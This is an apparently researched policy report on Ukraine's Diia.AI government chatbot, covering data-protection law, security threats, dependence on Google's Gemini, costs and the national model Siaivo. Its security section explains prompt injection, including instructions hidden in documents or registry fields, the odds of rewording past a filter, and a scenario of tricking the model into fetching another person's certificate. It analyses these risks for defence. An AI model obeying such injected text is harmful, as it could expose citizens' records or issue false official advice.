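The delay over bill 8153 doesn't seem to come from doubts about its quality. The ombudsman's office said in March 2025 that it met the GDPR's standards, and Council of Europe experts have also assessed it favourably. SUD.UA's *No one will be able to approach you with a camera* describes the bill's aim as giving people more control over their information. For Diia.AI, its most important provisions would require organisations to carry out impact assessments when processing poses a high risk to people's rights. Organisations would also have to report leaks to the regulator and the people affected, and explain clearly what they do with data. The bill would oblige the ministry to do much of what it recommended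 to others in its April guide.

The government planned for the new commission to start work by the end of 2026, but with the bill stalled in October, that date no longer looks achievable. Ihor Rozkladai of the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian organisation that works on media law, says money is one obstacle. Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at the Digital Security Lab who also sits on the ministry's expert committee on AI, doubts that Ukraine can easily find enough people who know both European law and the technology. She also wants to keep political parties, and bodies open to political influence, from appointing the commission's members. The commission's independence matters because it would have to supervise one of the government's most popular projects.

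Some critics think the ministry has no interest in a strong regulator. empr.media's *Ukraine Made No Progress on Personal Data Protection Despite EU Requirements*, an opinion piece about Diia as a whole, argues that an independent commission would have shut the platform down or never let it open. This seems exaggerated, because EU countries with independent regulators also run digital identity and public service apps, and the EU's common position rates Ukraine's delivery of public services as highly aligned with European standards. A regulator would more likely have let Diia.AI open on conditions, such as a published impact assessment and a test of the filter.

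## How could the assistant or the systems behind it be attacked?

The only attacks on Diia.AI that officials have described came from users who wrote messages meant to trick the assistant. There appears to be no public report of anyone getting another person's data this way. The state systems behind the chat are probably in greater danger, because hackers have broken into such systems before and a filter on the text sent to Google doesn't protect them.

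### What users tried

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine wrote in October 2025 that Ukrainians tried to "break" the assistant on the day it opened. The day after the app launch, Borniakov said that "a very large part" of the requests on the portal were "phishing", according to dev.ua. He seems to have meant fishing for information, since his examples were demands such as "Give me this". He also said that users constantly tried to break the bot's logic, which led the team to add another guardrail. Dev.ua reported that these attempts had since subsided somewhat.

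The number of attacks is unclear. According to the article, the portal version had received more than 6 million requests, and hacking attempts were the "lion's share", though that phrase is the outlet's, not Borniakov's. The ministry counted about 2 million messages. The larger figure may include several internal requests for each message, or it may be a mix-up with the portal's 6 million yearly users, since the article also confuses users with certificates. Many of the people counted as attackers were probably just curious about what a government chatbot could be made to say.

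The ministry hasn't published how many attempts the guardrails stopped or how many got through. In dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS* (2025), Ovcharenko says testing before the launch took about four times as much work as development. A red team, whose job is to attack its own organisation's software, tried to mislead the assistant, and the ministry built a test set of 50,000 to 60,000 messages. Ovcharenko says very few people know how to test assistants in Ukrainian, and that surzhyk makes the work harder.

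Even a respectable test set of that size can't rule out rare failures. If the assistant had handled 50,000 test messages without error, its true failure rate on similar messages could still be as high as 3 in 50,000, by a standard statistical rule. Over 2 million messages, that would be 120 failures. Attackers also write messages unlike those in the test. Holomb, who worked on the guardrail, warns that standard safety tools are far less reliable in real use than in laboratory tests.

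### How a message can mislead a model

An LLM receives the developer's instructions, the descriptions of services, the earlier conversation and the user's new message all as text. Developers train models to give their instructions priority, but no strict barrier separates an instruction from text that looks like one. A user can therefore write a message that the model treats as an order, an attack called prompt injection. If the model can only write replies, a successful injection produces a bad reply, but a model that can also call services may call the wrong one or fill in the wrong details.

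Hostile text can also come from someone other than the user. The ministry's April guide warns that attackers can hide commands in web pages, PDFs and emails, where a person won't notice them but an AI agent may follow them. Diia.AI seems less exposed to this than an agent that reads someone's inbox, because officials say it works from users' messages and the state's own texts about services. Keeping registry records away from Gemini also helps, because people choose some of what registries contain, such as company names, and could hide instructions there.

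A guardrail makes these attacks harder, but an attacker can keep rewording the same request. If a filter stops 99% of hostile messages and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one message through in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer tries.

The ministry could make the filter stricter, but it would then block more ordinary users. A filter that wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages would have blocked about 20,000 of the portal's 2 million messages, probably including some about war damage or injuries.

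Unlike an anonymous chatbot, Diia requires users to log in, so it can also slow down or suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious messages and identify the account's owner. The ministry hasn't said whether it does this.

### What a successful trick could achieve

Even if a hostile message gets past the filter and Gemini follows it, Gemini can only write text, and Diia's software controls whether that text triggers any action. The damage therefore depends on which services the software offers and whose identity it uses.

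For example, a stranger might log in under his own name and get Gemini to request a residence certificate for Olena Melnyk, the invented parent from the earlier example. He gets Olena's certificate if Diia uses the name that Gemini supplies. If Diia takes the user's identity from the login instead, he gets his own certificate or an error message.

The published descriptions suggest that Diia takes the safe approach. For a credit report, it uses the taxpayer number it has already verified, and parents pick from a list of their own children. There is no public information on whether every service follows the same rule, and each new service could introduce a mistake.

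| Possible harm | Does the described design prevent it? | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a benefit or rule | No, though supplying Gemini with official texts makes it rarer | Gemini misreads a text or invents a detail |
| A certificate the user didn't want | Partly | Gemini picks the wrong service and Diia doesn't ask the user to confirm |
| A certificate with false contents | Yes, as far as Gemini is concerned | The registry record is wrong, or someone alters Diia's software |
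| Another person's record | Yes, if Diia takes the identity from the login | Diia trusts a name supplied by Gemini, confuses two users, or lets in someone with a stolen login |

A wrong answer is the most likely of these and can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it. Holomb describes the assistant as working during an information war, and a screenshot of the state's chatbot making a false statement about mobilisation could spread widely. The ministry could use the saved chat to check whether the screenshot was genuine, but by then many people would have seen it.

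With the present services, an unwanted certificate does little harm because it goes to the person it describes. A traffic fine stays unpaid until the user decides to pay it.

The most serious failure would be access to another person's record, though an attacker is unlikely to get it through the chat. A programming error could also expose someone's data without any attack. If Diia replaces names with codes and then restores them using the key from a different conversation, Olena might see another family's name in her reply. A thief with her login wouldn't need to trick the model, and could also read her old chats on the portal unless she had deleted them.

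The potential harm from an attack will grow as the assistant gains services that change official records. Borniakov said he wants people to be able to say "register my car" or "register my address". Someone can ignore an unwanted certificate, but officials would have to correct a wrong address. For such services, Diia could show the proposed change on a confirmation screen generated by its own software, so that the user would see the actual change even if an attacker had manipulated Gemini.

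### The ministry's own advice

In April 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation published five rules for using AI agents: keep a human responsible, check what the AI produces, give it only the data it needs, start with simple tasks and have a way to shut it down. The ministry's *Delegate the routine to AI* (2026) says that the ministry already applies these approaches, and gives the Diia assistant as its example. Korovin, who worked on the assistant, co-wrote the guide.

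Diia.AI does best at limiting access. According to the ministry, Gemini receives no names or registry records and can request only the services that Diia has connected. The ministry also started small, with one certificate on the portal and three services in the app.

Human oversight is less clear, partly because the guide describes the assistant in two ways. Its summary table puts Diia.AI at level three, where a person only monitors the system, but the chapter on level two, where a person approves nearly every result, uses the assistant as its Ukrainian example. Users give that approval when they pay a traffic fine, but advice about a benefit gives them nothing to approve. Nobody could read thousands of messages a day, so whoever monitors the assistant would have to rely on alerts and samples. The ministry hasn't said who does this work.

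The rule about checking results matters more for advice than for certificates, which repeat what a registry contains. The guide recommends that assistants link to their sources and indicate when they are uncertain. If Diia.AI linked each answer to the official page it is based on, users could check the answer without knowing where to look.

An emergency shutdown is the only safeguard that the guide's table of technical controls rates as "critical". The ministry hasn't described one for Diia.AI, but switching the chat off should cause fairly little disruption, since Diia offered these services through ordinary menus and forms before the assistant. It would be harder to decide in advance what should trigger a shutdown and who may order it at night.

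The guide recommends logging each request, reply and action so that investigators can work out what went wrong. Even for the simplest systems, it suggests keeping the full exchange for anywhere from 30 days to more than three years. This can conflict with its advice not to store personal data longer than necessary. A log of unfiltered messages would be valuable to a hacker, and it could still contain a chat that the user thought they had deleted. Diia could keep the actions and the filtered text for longer than the original messages, which would preserve most of the evidence with less risk.

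### Attacks on the state's own systems

In Lviv in September 2025, Fedorov called social engineering, or deceiving people rather than breaking software, the biggest threat to the ministry. According to dev.ua, he said hackers try to reach the administrators of key systems by breaking into their relatives' phones and email. Someone who took over an administrator's account might be able to switch off the filter or read saved chats without having to trick Gemini.

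To counter this, the ministry set up a security centre at the state enterprise Diia and pays outsiders who report weaknesses. It also created a separate cybersecurity team that attacks the ministry's products. That team answers to a deputy minister in the same ministry, although the article calls it independent.

Attackers could also get in through contractors. In January 2022, about six weeks before the full-scale invasion, hackers defaced or disabled around 70 government websites, and the Diia site went offline. Malware also destroyed data on government computers. Ukraine's security service said that the attackers had broken into a company with administrator rights to the sites. Kitsoft, which had built many of them, confirmed that the attack had damaged its systems. Kitsoft later built the foundation of Diia.AI. The 2022 attack is weak evidence about the company's security today, but the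 ministry's promise to keep data inside the secure perimeter depends on the security of everyone with access.

On 19 December 2024, hackers attacked the Ministry of Justice's registries, which hold records of property, companies, births and marriages. The government blamed Russia and took the registries offline, and some Diia services stopped working. Full restoration took about a month. A similar attack now would stop any Diia.AI service that needed the affected registry, even if Gemini was working. The result could be worse if hackers secretly changed the records, because Diia would issue official certificates with false contents. Neither the guardrail nor the privacy filter would detect this, because both check only text in the chat.

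The third case may not have been a break-in. In September 2025, the month Diia.AI opened, an archive that supposedly held millions of records from Diia's user database appeared online. Oleksandr Fedienko, a member of parliament and cybersecurity expert, warned about it. In Glavnoe's *Ukraine's Digital Ministry Denies "Diia Data Leak"* (2025), Balashov says the ministry investigated and found that the archive consisted of old leaks from commercial sources, which someone had edited and padded with invented entries. He called the archive an attempt to undermine trust in state services.

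That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the ministry's own investigation, and Balashov's supporting arguments are weaker than they sound. He said that Diia doesn't store personal data and that anyone can check this in the source code, which has been public since March 2024. But no one can tell from the code which databases the ministry runs on its servers. The portal also now saves people's chats as they wrote them, including names, so a hacker who reached them would learn much more than from the filtered copies that go to Google.

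The number of attacks is growing. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says it has neutralised more than 16,000 Russian cyberattacks and critical incidents since February 2022. Ukraine had the third-highest number of recorded attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, behind the United States and Israel, according to a Microsoft report cited by Балаєва (2026) in *ИИ уже помогает хакерам атаковать Украину*.

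In *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks*, Ilves and Rogers (2026) attribute a 2,500% rise in low-severity attacks in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier, to AI. They describe Russian AI agents that move between machines in a network by themselves, while human operators decide whether to steal data or shut a service down. The targets include private notaries, who can enter property transactions in state registries. A hacker with a notary's access could therefore change a record without breaking into Diia.

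Balashov said in October that the security centre at the state enterprise Diia can identify some attacks as AI-assisted with almost complete certainty. The centre also uses AI to search its logs, though he said it can miss things an experienced specialist would spot. Later that month, Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi ordered every executive body to urgently form a cybersecurity team, InternetUA reported. He said the main digital agencies could already repel AI-assisted attacks and that he expected the same of the rest. Diia draws on registries run by many bodies, so the reliability of each certificate depends on the security of the body that holds the record.

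Criminals can also avoid all these defences by building a copy of the service. In June 2026 the ministry blocked a website that imitated Diia, according to Expert.com.ua. Diia.AI may make such copies more convincing, because people are getting used to telling a government chat about their problems. The ministry could tell users that the real assistant already identifies them from their login, so a chat that asks for their taxpayer number or bank password is probably fake.

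## Could Ukraine lose access to Gemini, or pay for relying on it?

Ukraine could lose access to Gemini, because only Google can run the model and Google has to obey US law. In June 2026 the US government made another American company, Anthropic, withdraw its two strongest models for nearly three weeks. There is no public sign that anyone has restricted Diia.AI this way. If someone did, people would lose the chat but could still use nearly everything else in Diia. Google currently charges nothing for the model, and if it started charging, the bill would be small at the portal's level of use.

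### What Kyslyi told Reuters

Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, told Reuters on 7 July 2026 that Ukraine would favour AI systems it can run on its own servers, Marchandon and Lo Nostro report. The policy is meant to keep providers from restricting or switching off tools that the government, businesses and the military use. It limits the use of models that stay under the provider's control, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's main ones.

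Google keeps control of Gemini in the same way, and Kyslyi called Gemini an "interim" solution. The article gives no date for replacing it but says Ukraine's own model, based on Google's open-weight Gemma, was due in the autumn.

Kyslyi said there are "no restrictions" on a foreign vendor that lets Ukraine run its model on Ukrainian servers, and he called the model "essentially a commodity". The second point is partly true for Diia.AI. The ministry could change the model without rebuilding Diia's services, because Kitsoft describes them to Gemini through a standard protocol and its Liquio platform carries them out. The ministry would still have to test the new model in Ukrainian, which was most of the work the first time.

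According to Kyslyi, the US order to Anthropic reinforced the policy. He said it showed that AI sovereignty is "a necessity".

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

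Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It disagreed with the order, arguing that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests the most likely basis is a 2018 export control law, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

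The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic said customers would regain access to Fable the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers had therefore had Fable back for almost a week when Kyslyi spoke. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce can still reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change. OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

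A similar order to Google would stop Diia.AI even if it uses servers in the EU, because the Anthropic order depended on the user's nationality, not the location of the servers. But the order covered only Anthropic's most capable models, and the ministry built Diia.AI on Gemini Flash, a fast, cheap model. Some observers also suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which it had already labelled a supply chain risk. If they were right, the case is weaker evidence that Google could receive a similar order.

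Diia.AI may not be able to stay on Google's cheaper models indefinitely, because Google retires its older models. Google Cloud already classes Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, as a "Google Frontier Model" with separate terms. A future order aimed at powerful models could cover more of what Google sells.

### The suspension of March 2025

The United States had already suspended support for Ukraine once to put pressure on it. On 5 March 2025, CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the US had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, the same week it halted military aid. Reuters' *US pauses intelligence sharing with Ukraine, adding pressure for Russia peace deal* describes the pause as a way to make Zelenskyy cooperate with President Donald Trump on peace talks.

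The next day, Ukrainian forces lost access to Maxar satellite images that the US government buys and shares, a Ukrainian military source told ABC News. The US agency that runs the portal for those images confirmed the suspension and cited the administration's directive on Ukraine (Seyler, 2025).

The pause lasted about a week. The United States resumed sharing intelligence after talks with Ukraine in Jeddah on 11 March, where the two sides provisionally agreed on a 30-day ceasefire, according to Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*. Users reported on 12 March that they could access the satellite images again, according to Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*.

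The United States withdrew only what it was providing to Ukraine directly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that satellite companies could still photograph Ukraine and sell the images to its government. Industry sources added that the US had never used its power to block such sales abroad. On that precedent, a commercial service such as Gemini would have stayed available, but the order to Anthropic 15 months later did stop a commercial service.

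The worst case for Ukraine would combine the two, with the US government ordering Google to stop serving Ukraine in order to win a concession. This seems unlikely, because cutting off a chatbot that handles residence certificates would give Washington much less leverage than withholding warnings of Russian missiles, and it would damage Google's reputation with its other foreign customers.

### Google's own reasons to restrict the service

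Google can also act without an order. Its customers have to follow its rules on misuse, and Diia's users have repeatedly tried to make the assistant misbehave. In November 2026 Google Cloud made generally available a label that lets an application attach an anonymised user code to each request. Google can then trace a violation to the user responsible, which it says helps prevent "enforcement actions across an entire Google Cloud project". An action against Diia.AI's project could affect everyone who uses the chat.

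The label can reduce privacy, because a code that never changed would let Google link all of a person's messages. It's not known whether Diia uses the label. Diia's guardrail blocks some hostile messages before they reach Google, and Google would presumably contact the ministry before suspending a service that it advertises as a showcase.

Diia.AI could also run short of computing capacity, which is a more ordinary risk. In May 2026 the ministry was working out how many servers Diia.AI would need at peak times and negotiating with Google for more resources and special support terms, according to Компьютерное Обозрение.

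### What the free tokens are worth

Kyslyi said the tokens for Diia.AI cost the state budget nothing because Google provides them free. Компьютерное Обозрение reported that the project was starting with cloud resources granted by Google. Neither account specifies how long the grant lasts or how much use it covers.

Google's list prices give a rough idea of its value. Suppose each message requires 5,000 input tokens for Diia's instructions, the service descriptions, any official texts, the earlier conversation and the message itself, and each reply takes another 500. These figures are assumptions, because the ministry hasn't published token counts. Google estimates about four characters per token, though Ukrainian usually needs more tokens than English for the same text.

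The portal's 2 million messages up to May 2026 would then have used 10 billion input tokens and 1 billion output tokens. The table uses the standard rates in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. For the Gemini 3 and 4 models, these are the rates for processing in a chosen region, such as the EU, which are 10% higher than the global rates.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 2 million messages |
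|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | $2,100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 / $2.50 | $5,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.275 / $1.65 | $4,400 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until the end of 2026 | $0.825 / $4.125 | $12,375 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.65 / $8.25 | $24,750 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from 1 December 2026 | $4.40 / $22.00 | $66,000 |

Even the highest figure is less than half a percent of the roughly $18 million that the state set aside for the portal in 2025. The true cost could be several times higher or lower. Newer models often generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and Google charges for it as output. If that added 1,500 tokens to each reply, the cost on Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2027 would double to $49,500. Google also charges 1.5 times as much for a fine-tuned model in a chosen region.

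Caching would cut the $24,750 to about $12,900 if Google could reuse 4,000 of the 5,000 input tokens each time. If the ministry ever has to pay, it will therefore have a financial reason to leave caching on, even though it stores data temporarily.

The app, which had 3 million users within a month, could make the bill more noticeable. If each user sent five messages a month, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost about $186,000 a month at 2027 prices. That is $2.2 million a year, or about an eighth of the portal's 2025 budget. Five messages a month is probably too high an estimate, since the portal's users had sent fewer than six each in eight and a half months.

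Ukraine could therefore afford Gemini if the grant ended. The ministry has less control over the price. The 2027 rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost twelve times the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The newer model is more capable, and Flash-Lite models cost much less, but the ministry can't keep using the old model at the old price.

### When Google retires a model

Google Cloud released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025 and set 1 June 2026 as its retirement date. A month before a model retires, Google stops giving new customers access to it. Software that requests the model after it retires normally gets an error.

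Diia.AI launched on the portal with this model, and the ministry had nine months to replace it. The app version launched 18 days before the deadline, so either it used a newer model from the start or the ministry had to switch models while a million people were trying the assistant for the first time.

If the ministry chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the replacement, it soon faced another change. Google first planned to retire that model in June 2026, then moved the date to 16 October, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*.

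A newer model usually performs better overall and may understand Ukrainian better, but it can still do worse at a task the ministry has already tested. It might choose a different service when a request is ambiguous, or a trick that failed on the old model might work on it. If Diia replaces names with codes such as PERSON_1, the new model might also miscopy a code, and Diia would then be unable to restore the name.

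Google advises customers to test every "mission critical" feature when they change models. For Diia.AI, that would mean rerunning the ministry's test messages and having people judge the answers that differ. This should take less work than the first round of testing because the test set already exists.

Some model changes break software outright. Developers can set some Gemini models to do only minimal reasoning so that they reply faster. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the fast model that Google Cloud released in November 2026, returns an error when given that setting. A programmer can fix this in minutes, but users will run into the error if nobody catches it first.

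If the ministry did fine-tune Gemini, it would also have to fine-tune the new model, which may not be possible straight away. For example, customers could already use Gemini 3.8 Flash before Google made fine-tuning of it generally available on 20 November 2026.

This is all normal for software, but a state at war has a particular problem because Google sets the deadline. If Russian hackers had disabled the registries in late May, the ministry's engineers would still have had to change the model by 1 June.

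### What US authorities can demand

American law can apply to data stored in Europe. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US providers must produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, even if they store it abroad. To get the content of messages, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime.

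Under a separate power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US intelligence agencies can require American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States for foreign intelligence. A special court approves the general rules each year but not individual targets. In principle, a foreign government's cloud account could be a target. Congress renewed the power in 2024 for two years, so its terms may have changed since.

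Google could challenge an order in court. It could also cite Article 48 of the GDPR, under which a foreign court's order alone does not justify sending personal data out of the EU. The conflict between US and EU law would put Google in a difficult position, but the US authorities could still win.

Removing names greatly reduces what investigators could obtain about a particular person. Suppose they wanted everything that Olena Melnyk, the invented parent from the earlier examples, had asked Diia. Google would have no account in her name to search, because all the requests come from Diia. If Diia replaces names with codes, the key matching them is in Ukraine, where an order to Google doesn't reach it. Google can also hand over only what it still has, which may be nothing if caching is off and it hasn't flagged any messages for misuse.

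Filtering protects less against an agency that collects messages as they arrive, because the agency would still get the indirect identifiers and the patterns across many messages. But the US government has better sources on the war, so the messages would probably be of little use to it.

Ukraine may keep data on foreign clouds that is far more sensitive than the requests it sends to Gemini. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation wrote in February 2026 that it had moved services from local systems to Google's cloud. If those services store registry records there in a form that Google can read, a US order for the records would matter much more than one for Diia.AI's messages.

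### The case for a foreign cloud

The danger to Diia.AI from Google or the US government is hypothetical so far, while Russia constantly attacks Ukraine's own computers. Microsoft reported in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that Russia targeted a government data centre in an early cruise missile attack. The Ukrainian state kept working partly because it had quickly copied its systems to commercial clouds elsewhere in Europe. Amazon supplied portable storage devices to carry records out of the country.

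The ministry makes the same argument about Google. According to its February article, moving to Google's cloud protected government data from missile strikes and from cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. It also says the cloud can automatically check every device and point of entry, which the ministry's older local systems couldn't do. The article reported on a study that Google presented at the Munich Security Conference, and both Google and the ministry benefit if the move is seen as a success. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, because it sells cloud services. But the basic point that a copy abroad is safer from missiles doesn't depend on their claims.

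Russia's bombing of the Ukrainian power grid since 2022 strengthens the argument for using Google's data centres, because AI uses a lot of power. One server with eight AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, and a service with millions of users would need a number of these servers, along with cooling and generators. If a strike destroyed the chips, Ukraine would have to buy and import new ones, whereas Google can move the work to another data centre.

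Google also has more security staff and a bigger security budget than the ministry could afford. But in September 2025 Google Cloud discovered that an error on its platform had sent replies meant for some users to the wrong recipients. The error affected certain models from other companies but not Gemini. A similar error with Gemini could show one citizen a reply meant for another, though that reply wouldn't contain personal details if Diia adds them on its own servers.

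Ukraine's experience also supports this side. The Justice Ministry's registries took about a month to recover from the December 2024 attack, longer than Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 and much longer than Ukraine went without American intelligence. Efforts to protect Diia from interruptions should probably start with Ukrainian systems.

The wartime argument is strongest for stored data, however, and Diia.AI doesn't need Google to store anything. If Ukraine lost a registry without a backup, it might never recover all the records, whereas if it lost access to Gemini, it would still have its registries and saved chats. A state can also keep copies of a registry with several companies in several countries so that no single company can block its access, but it can't do this with Gemini because Google doesn't let anyone copy the model.

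Ukraine can also put servers abroad without giving up control of the model. It could run a downloadable model on rented servers in several European countries, which would keep the system safe from missiles and make Ukraine much less dependent on any one provider. The on-premise systems Kyslyi prefers would reduce the risk from foreign companies but increase the risk from Russian strikes, unless some of them were outside Ukraine.

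### What would still work without Gemini

Removing personal data limits what Google or the US government can learn, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant will keep working, because filtered messages still need a model to answer them. The ministry's public statements about Diia.AI have mostly concerned confidentiality, and Kyslyi's interview is the clearest sign that it also takes continuity seriously.

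Most of Diia, including its display of documents from the registries, doesn't involve Gemini. People also use Diia to apply for monthly payments for displaced persons and for compensation for damaged homes. Valeriia Koval, a deputy minister, told WIRED Greece in September 2026 that the compensation had passed 100 billion hryvnias and that more than 75,000 couples had married through Diia by video call. These services existed without the assistant, so they should continue if it stops.

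| Service | What it depends on | If Google stopped providing Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Digital documents | Diia and the registries | Would still work |
| Certificates and fines through ordinary menus | Diia, the registries and payment systems | Would still work |
| Applications for displaced people's payments or housing compensation | Diia and the registries | Would still work |
| Diia.AI, including voice mode | Gemini, as well as Diia | Would stop until the ministry connected another model |
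| Credit report ordered in the chat | Gemini, Diia and the credit bureau | The chat route would stop, but the bureau would still have the report |
| AI tools in Mriia and Diia.Osvita | Gemini, under the partnership with Google | The tools would stop, but the rest of both services should work |
| Support consultant in messaging apps | ChatGPT, when it launched | Would still work, unless the restriction also covered OpenAI |

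These answers are based on how officials and Kitsoft describe the system. The ministry doesn't appear to have published or publicly tested a plan for losing Gemini. If access were lost, it would most affect people who find menus difficult, including those who rely on the voice mode.

The ministry could connect another company's remote model as a reserve. That would help if Google had a technical failure, but not necessarily if the US government restricted American models in general. The second company would also receive citizens' messages, so the ministry would have to check that company's contract and settings too.

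The ministry has improvised a replacement in worse conditions. When Russia invaded in 2022, the state closed its registries to protect the data, and the usual digital passports disappeared from the app while soldiers and police were checking papers everywhere. Koval said that within days Diia had added a temporary identity document with passport details and a taxpayer number. Replacing a chat with a search box and a list of links would be much easier.

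Losing Gemini would be harder to cope with if the assistant replaced the menus. According to the entry Ukraine supplied to the OECD database, the ministry ultimately wants Diia.AI to be the "single access point" for all public services on the portal. If people could reach services only through the chat, losing Gemini would cut them off from those services even if every registry still worked. The ministry can avoid this fairly cheaply by keeping an ordinary menu route to each service.

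## Can Ukraine replace Gemini with a model it controls?

Ukraine could probably run Diia.AI on its own servers with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet. As of early December 2026, the national model, Siaivo, is still unreleased, and published accounts conflict on whether Diia.AI will use it. The ministry has opened a small data centre but has not announced moving any of the assistant's work there.

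### Siaivo's missed dates

Siaivo ("radiance") is a version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, that the ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar are adapting to Ukrainian. They agreed in June 2025 to build it. According to Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026), Kyivstar develops the model, hires the team and pays for the work. The ministry coordinates experts, prepares the training data and sets the ethical rules.

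They chose to adapt an existing model partly because training one from nothing takes much longer. Even so, the release date has moved repeatedly:

| Date of the promise | What officials or developers promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A first version by December 2025 | They missed the date |
| March 2026 | A public beta test in late spring | Only a closed test had begun by mid-June |
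| June 2026 | A finished model by mid-November | The ministry set a later date in August |
| August 2026 | A test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027 | January was still the plan in late October |

Andrii Zheliezniak, who leads the introduction of analytics at Kyivstar, told Економічна правда that the team was first training a small model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The small model is practice for the large one, which costs far more to train. The closed test that Главком reported in June therefore probably used the small model.

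The model had a name before it was released to the public. In March, 136,090 people voted on the name in the Diia app, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Siaivo* (2026).

Preparing training data is one cause of delay. InternetUA reported in August that the team was collecting texts from about 90 state bodies, universities, media and other institutions. The state archives alone had supplied more than 10 terabytes of material, some of it still on paper. In November the developers were looking for volunteers to check automatically recognised text against the original scans and correct mistakes.

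On 11 November the Cabinet also gave the ministry three months to create a national collection of texts for training language models, InternetUA reported. That deadline falls in February 2027 at the earliest, but the ministry plans to release the collection with Siaivo in January. January is still possible because a first test version doesn't need every text, though another delay wouldn't be surprising after the earlier ones.

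The collection raises its own privacy question, because government bodies must supply depersonalised data sets for it on request. If those sets still contain details that identify people, the damage will be harder to undo than a leak from one chat, because nobody can recall a model trained on them once people have downloaded it.

### Which model would Diia.AI use?

The model that replaces Gemini may be the Diia AI LLM rather than Siaivo. The Ministry of Digital Transformation announced this second project in March 2026, describing it as a language model for AI services in Diia, trained on data about government services. The ministry's *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026) lists it among several small models for particular fields, including one that would help judges draft decisions.

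A small specialised model would suit Diia.AI well, because the assistant mostly has to recognise which service someone wants and explain official rules. But the ministry set no release date for the Diia AI LLM, and there seems to have been no public news of it since the announcement. Kyslyi has since replaced Danylo Tsvok, the chief AI officer who announced the model, and may have other priorities.

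Reports differ on Siaivo's role. InternetUA wrote on 10 August that it would become the basis for future services, including Diia.AI. A day later, Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027* quoted Ferchuk, the minister, as saying she did not think it would be connected with Diia.

Both could be right. The newspaper had asked Ferchuk whether people would use Siaivo through the Diia app or through a separate interface, so she may have meant only that Siaivo won't launch as a feature of the app. Developers could still use it to run the assistant later. But her answer suggests that the January release isn't meant to replace Gemini.

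Diia.AI would also need computers to run the released model. Borniakov said in NV's *Ukraine commits to hosting and maintaining its AI servers on domestic soil* (2025) that state agencies and businesses would get the model free but would have to arrange their own infrastructure, which he called the main cost.

### The AI Factory and Beyond.pl

The ministry is building the state's own infrastructure, the AI Factory, with the American chip company NVIDIA, and launched it at the end of the summer. In October, Ferchuk called it "our small data centre", according to Finance.ua, and said she wanted to invite investors to build a much larger one in Ukraine. Neither that report nor NV's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026) gives the cost, location or number of chips. The war is an obvious reason to keep the location secret, but the ministry could publish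 the capacity.

*Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026) reports that Kyivstar and the Economy Ministry signed a memorandum in June for a separate data centre project, whose first phase could need at least 3 to 5 megawatts of power and tens of millions of dollars. Kyivstar's parent company, VEON, would provide financial backing. A memorandum is a statement of intent, so this capacity can't be counted yet.

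Diia.AI would also have to compete for any computing capacity Ukraine builds. Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, told Reuters that the military was the country's biggest user of AI and that its computing had to stay in Ukraine. If chips run short, a chat service that issues residence certificates is unlikely to get priority over the army.

For training, the ministry turned to Beyond.pl, a Polish company with its own data centres. Beyond.pl agreed to provide computing power for the government's models and to train Ukrainian specialists on NVIDIA DGX B200 servers. The ministry planned to use these or similar machines in the AI Factory.

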